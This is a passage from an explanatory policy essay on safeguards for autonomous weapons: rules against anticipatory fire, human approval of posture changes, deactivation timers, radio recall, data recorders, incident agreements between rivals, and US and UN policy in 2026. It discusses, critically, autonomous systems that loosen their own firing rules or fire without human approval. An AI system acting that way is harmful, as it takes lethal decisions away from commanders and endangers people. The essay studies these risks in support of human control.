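| Recall by radio | Trigger, in reverse | Only if the order arrived before the shot |
| Recorded data | After the engagement | No |

Leys would forbid a swarm to fire in anticipatory self-defence unless human life is at risk. If a missile radar locked on to drones over a disputed border, the drones could dodge but could not attack the launcher until the missile had exploded. The rule requires evidence of an attack, where the software would otherwise act on a prediction. The choice between launching and holding fire in the Soviet false alarm of 1983 also depended on whether to wait for such evidence. Lin-Greenberg's wargames also support the rule, since none of the teams that lost a drone recommended a strike.

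Leys considers the military disadvantage small, because a swarm can lose 5 to 10 per cent of its drones and carry on. The disadvantage could be larger. In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so losing 10 per cent of the drones reduces the swarm's strength by 19 per cent, and losing half reduces it by 75 per cent. Shugart warns in a CNAS report that a smaller navy that fires missiles first, and by surprise, may become the larger one within minutes. An admiral would be much less willing to risk a fleet in this way than an army would be to risk one cheap patrol vehicle.

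The exception for human life is hard to avoid, but it brings back the original problem. If the software classifies the unlit vehicle as a bomb heading for the post, the exception lets it fire early, with no more information about the vehicle than it had before. A stricter version could require the officer to confirm that people are in danger, but the officer would have the same thermal image and the same few seconds to decide.

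A requirement for human approval of any posture change would apply much earlier. It would stop the patrol from loosening its own rules when it detects gunfire or loses its link, and it would prevent planners from tying the firing rules to the alert level. It would also take less time than approving every shot, since a commander might change the posture only once in a night. The Soviet Union kept a similar limit even on Perimeter, whose posture only the top leaders could change. But human approval does not guarantee a good decision, as US leaders approved the looser rules under which the Vincennes fired.

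Requiring commanders to approve a weapon's posture has a drawback when they cannot communicate with the weapon. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs weapons that can finish a mission without human control when communications are impossible. Commanders could approve the posture of such a weapon before launch but could not adjust it afterwards, so they would have to choose rules in advance that might prove too cautious or too aggressive.

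Limiting how long and where a counter-attack posture applies reduces the harm if it was the wrong choice. US air defenders already schedule rule changes that take effect even if communications fail, and they could schedule the end of a readier posture in the same way. However, an opponent who learns the end time can wait for it. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Scharre, suggests closing some places to autonomous systems, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes and territory that two states both claim. But a government may think that staying out of disputed territory weakens its claim. States will accept such limits most readily where they already agree that an area is in dispute and have arrangements to keep their forces apart.

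If the link fails unexpectedly, the weapon can return to restrained rules automatically. Leys suggests that if a submersible receives no confirmation for, say, 72 hours that fighting continues, it should stop hunting and fire only when the Caroline test allows. In Leys's earlier scenario, the ceasefire came two weeks after the two sides had wrecked each other's communications. With this timer, the submersible would have stopped hunting about 11 days before the ceasefire, and the Chinese cruiser would have survived. The United States would also have lost 11 days of attacks during the war.

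An enemy could exploit the timer by jamming the link for three days. Leys accepts this, because the weapon could still defend itself and a missed opportunity breaks no law. Some land mines already deactivate themselves after a set time. In a related provision, the 2012 version of US Directive 3000.09 called for autonomous weapons to end an engagement or ask an operator for instructions if they could not complete it in the time the commander intended.

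Recall by radio gives the commander longer to change a decision. The need for it predates autonomous weapons. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not arrived. Leys proposes very low frequency radio as a backup, which carries little data but enough to tell a submersible whether a war is still going on. The navy would have to protect the transmitter and keep an enemy from faking its messages. A receiver that accepted only orders to tighten the rules would limit what a hacker could do. However, Leys wants a two-way link so that a weapon could also report an attack.

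A recall order can end a counter-attack posture, but it will seldom come in time to stop a particular shot. USS Gettysburg's strike group took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire, even with a working radio.

Recording data cannot stop a weapon from firing either. Leys's "orange box" rule, named after the colour of aircraft flight recorders, would require a weapon to save the data behind its decision, and send as much as possible to a friendly system, before it fires. Sending the data matters for a Harpy, which destroys itself and its records when it hits a radar. If an enemy had put a decoy radar on a school, the state that launched the Harpy would otherwise have no evidence of why it attacked. Even good records may not explain a mistake. The Aegis recordings showed what the Iranian airliner had done, but not why the crew believed the opposite.

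A networked swarm can easily transmit data, as Leys says, but a stealthy submersible could reveal its position by doing so. Sharing logs is also politically risky. They can support a government's claim that an incident was a malfunction, which offers a way to back down, but they can also disprove that claim by showing that the patrol obeyed its rules. A government that foresees this may prefer to keep its logs secret, and the neighbour may then assume the worst.

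### Rules between rivals

All of these safeguards are settings that the owner can change and a neighbour cannot see. States try to deal with this through confidence-building measures, which are steps to reduce mistrust and avoid wars that nobody wants, such as sharing information, giving notice of exercises or agreeing how their ships should behave.

The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of talks. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, set out how ships should communicate their movements, and provided for regular consultation. According to Shugart's CNAS report, the agreement made collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe, though Soviet warships were again pushing against US ships in the 1980s. Relations between the two countries also changed a good deal over the same years, which may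 have contributed to the improvement.

In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the same pattern. It would set rules of the road for autonomous craft, have states give notice before sending them into disputed areas, and perhaps add a hotline between the two militaries. States could also use it to agree on a pause in firing, like the trading halt in the 2010 crash. The paper also discusses a "shoot-second posture", under which no autonomous weapon fires unless someone has fired on it. If both sides kept to this rule, neither side's autonomous weapons would start an exchange of fire.

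Horowitz and Scharre see an advantage in such rules over ordinary arms control, because a neighbour can watch what the patrol does. That works for most rules, such as keeping a distance or staying out of an area. It helps less with a rule against shooting first, because the neighbour cannot see a violation until the patrol fires. Horowitz and Scharre also consider marks, lights or radio signals that would show how autonomous a machine is. If the posture changes overnight, a painted mark will be out of date. A light could be changed to match, but its owner controls it, so a neighbour can rely on it only if the owner has little reason to lie.

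Experts in the Spratly Islands exercise considered standard signals and limits on armed craft. Shugart would also extend existing agreements between the United States and China to uncrewed aircraft and ships, and ban nuclear weapons on all of them. The report recommends a way to indicate that an operator has lost control of a craft. Warning others before a collision could make a claim of malfunction more credible than if it were made only afterwards, but a government that planned an attack could send the same warning.

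Existing rules do not fit uncrewed craft well. Breaking Defense notes that some require a permanent lookout, which a boat with nobody on board cannot have. Lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed craft is a vessel, according to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, and its right to sail freely may depend on the answer.

### If the rival does not comply

Sceptics of agreed rules have plenty of examples. Chinese warships have made dangerously close approaches to US ships despite a maritime safety agreement meant to prevent them. In March 2023, a Russian military aircraft harassed a US Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and Shugart doubts, in a CNAS report, that any agreed rule would have prevented this. India and China had several agreements about their disputed border, yet their troops fought deadly clashes there in 2020.

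In the Indian case, partly broken agreements probably still saved lives. The troops mostly fought with fists and clubs, in line with earlier agreements against using firearms there. Shugart adds that both sides now regularly violate the agreements, so the benefit may not last.

Whether a rule survives depends largely on how much a state stands to lose by obeying it when the other side does not. Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS paper cites the old law on capturing ships at sea, which submarines in the First World War could follow only by surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. The law gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. By shooting second, the border army would lose at most one vehicle, but a fleet that expects the first salvo to decide the battle could be defeated. Governments can therefore be expected to follow the rule at the border and drop it at sea, whatever they have signed.

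A state can adopt the rule alone if following it requires little sacrifice. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to announcing which side of the road one will drive on, which helps if the other driver also wants to avoid a crash. One side's restraint can also be enough to end an exchange of counter-attacks. Shugart warns that in a crisis a government may treat a broken agreement as grounds for escalation. A unilateral rule avoids this risk because the rival never accepted it and so cannot break it.

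None of these safeguards restrains a rival that wants to fight. Hotlines may also fail in a crisis. Shugart observes that China seems to treat military communication links as a reward for better relations, so they are likely to be silent when relations are worst.

### The position in late 2026

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The latest version recorded in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website). It does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander who put the patrol at weapons free after careful thought could argue that this decision was itself the appropriate judgement.

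Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons and found that it did not radically change the 2012 version. Leys had criticised that version for containing almost nothing about the law on starting a war beyond a warning against "unintended engagements".

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. According to Small Wars Journal, the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. That requirement could cover what triggers a posture switch if the Pentagon took it to mean that a named officer must approve each switch.

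The directive's scope is also disputed. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating its definitions, which people interpret differently. CSIS wants them to cover the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets, as well as the drone that strikes. A wider definition would matter in a crisis because the program that loosens the patrol's rules might run at headquarters rather than in the patrol.

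Other US documents point towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

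A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but the panel's vote did not make them law. Legislative text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, would require the defence secretary to notify Congress of any waiver of the directive within 30 days, giving the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. In a crisis of a week or two, the notice could arrive after the weapon had fired.

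The United States and China signed agreements on the safety of military encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents between them have continued. Those agreements were written with crewed ships and aircraft in mind, and the 2024 agreement between the two presidents on human control concerned only nuclear weapons. None of these agreements settles who may loosen the firing rules of a conventional autonomous weapon, or obliges either government to tell the other when such a weapon fires by mistake. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for confidence-building measures that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

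The UN talks in Geneva have produced no binding rules. More than 120 countries met there in November 2026, and nearly 100 wanted to adopt such rules quickly, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and any decision requires every member's agreement. The members gave themselves two more years to work on proposals, which may be optional.

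The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year. It wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and limit their other uses to military objectives. Under that proposal, the patrol could not lawfully fire on a vehicle merely because it had not been identified as friendly. A person or machine would first have to establish that the vehicle was a military target. The restrained rules already require this step, but the counter-attack rules omit it.
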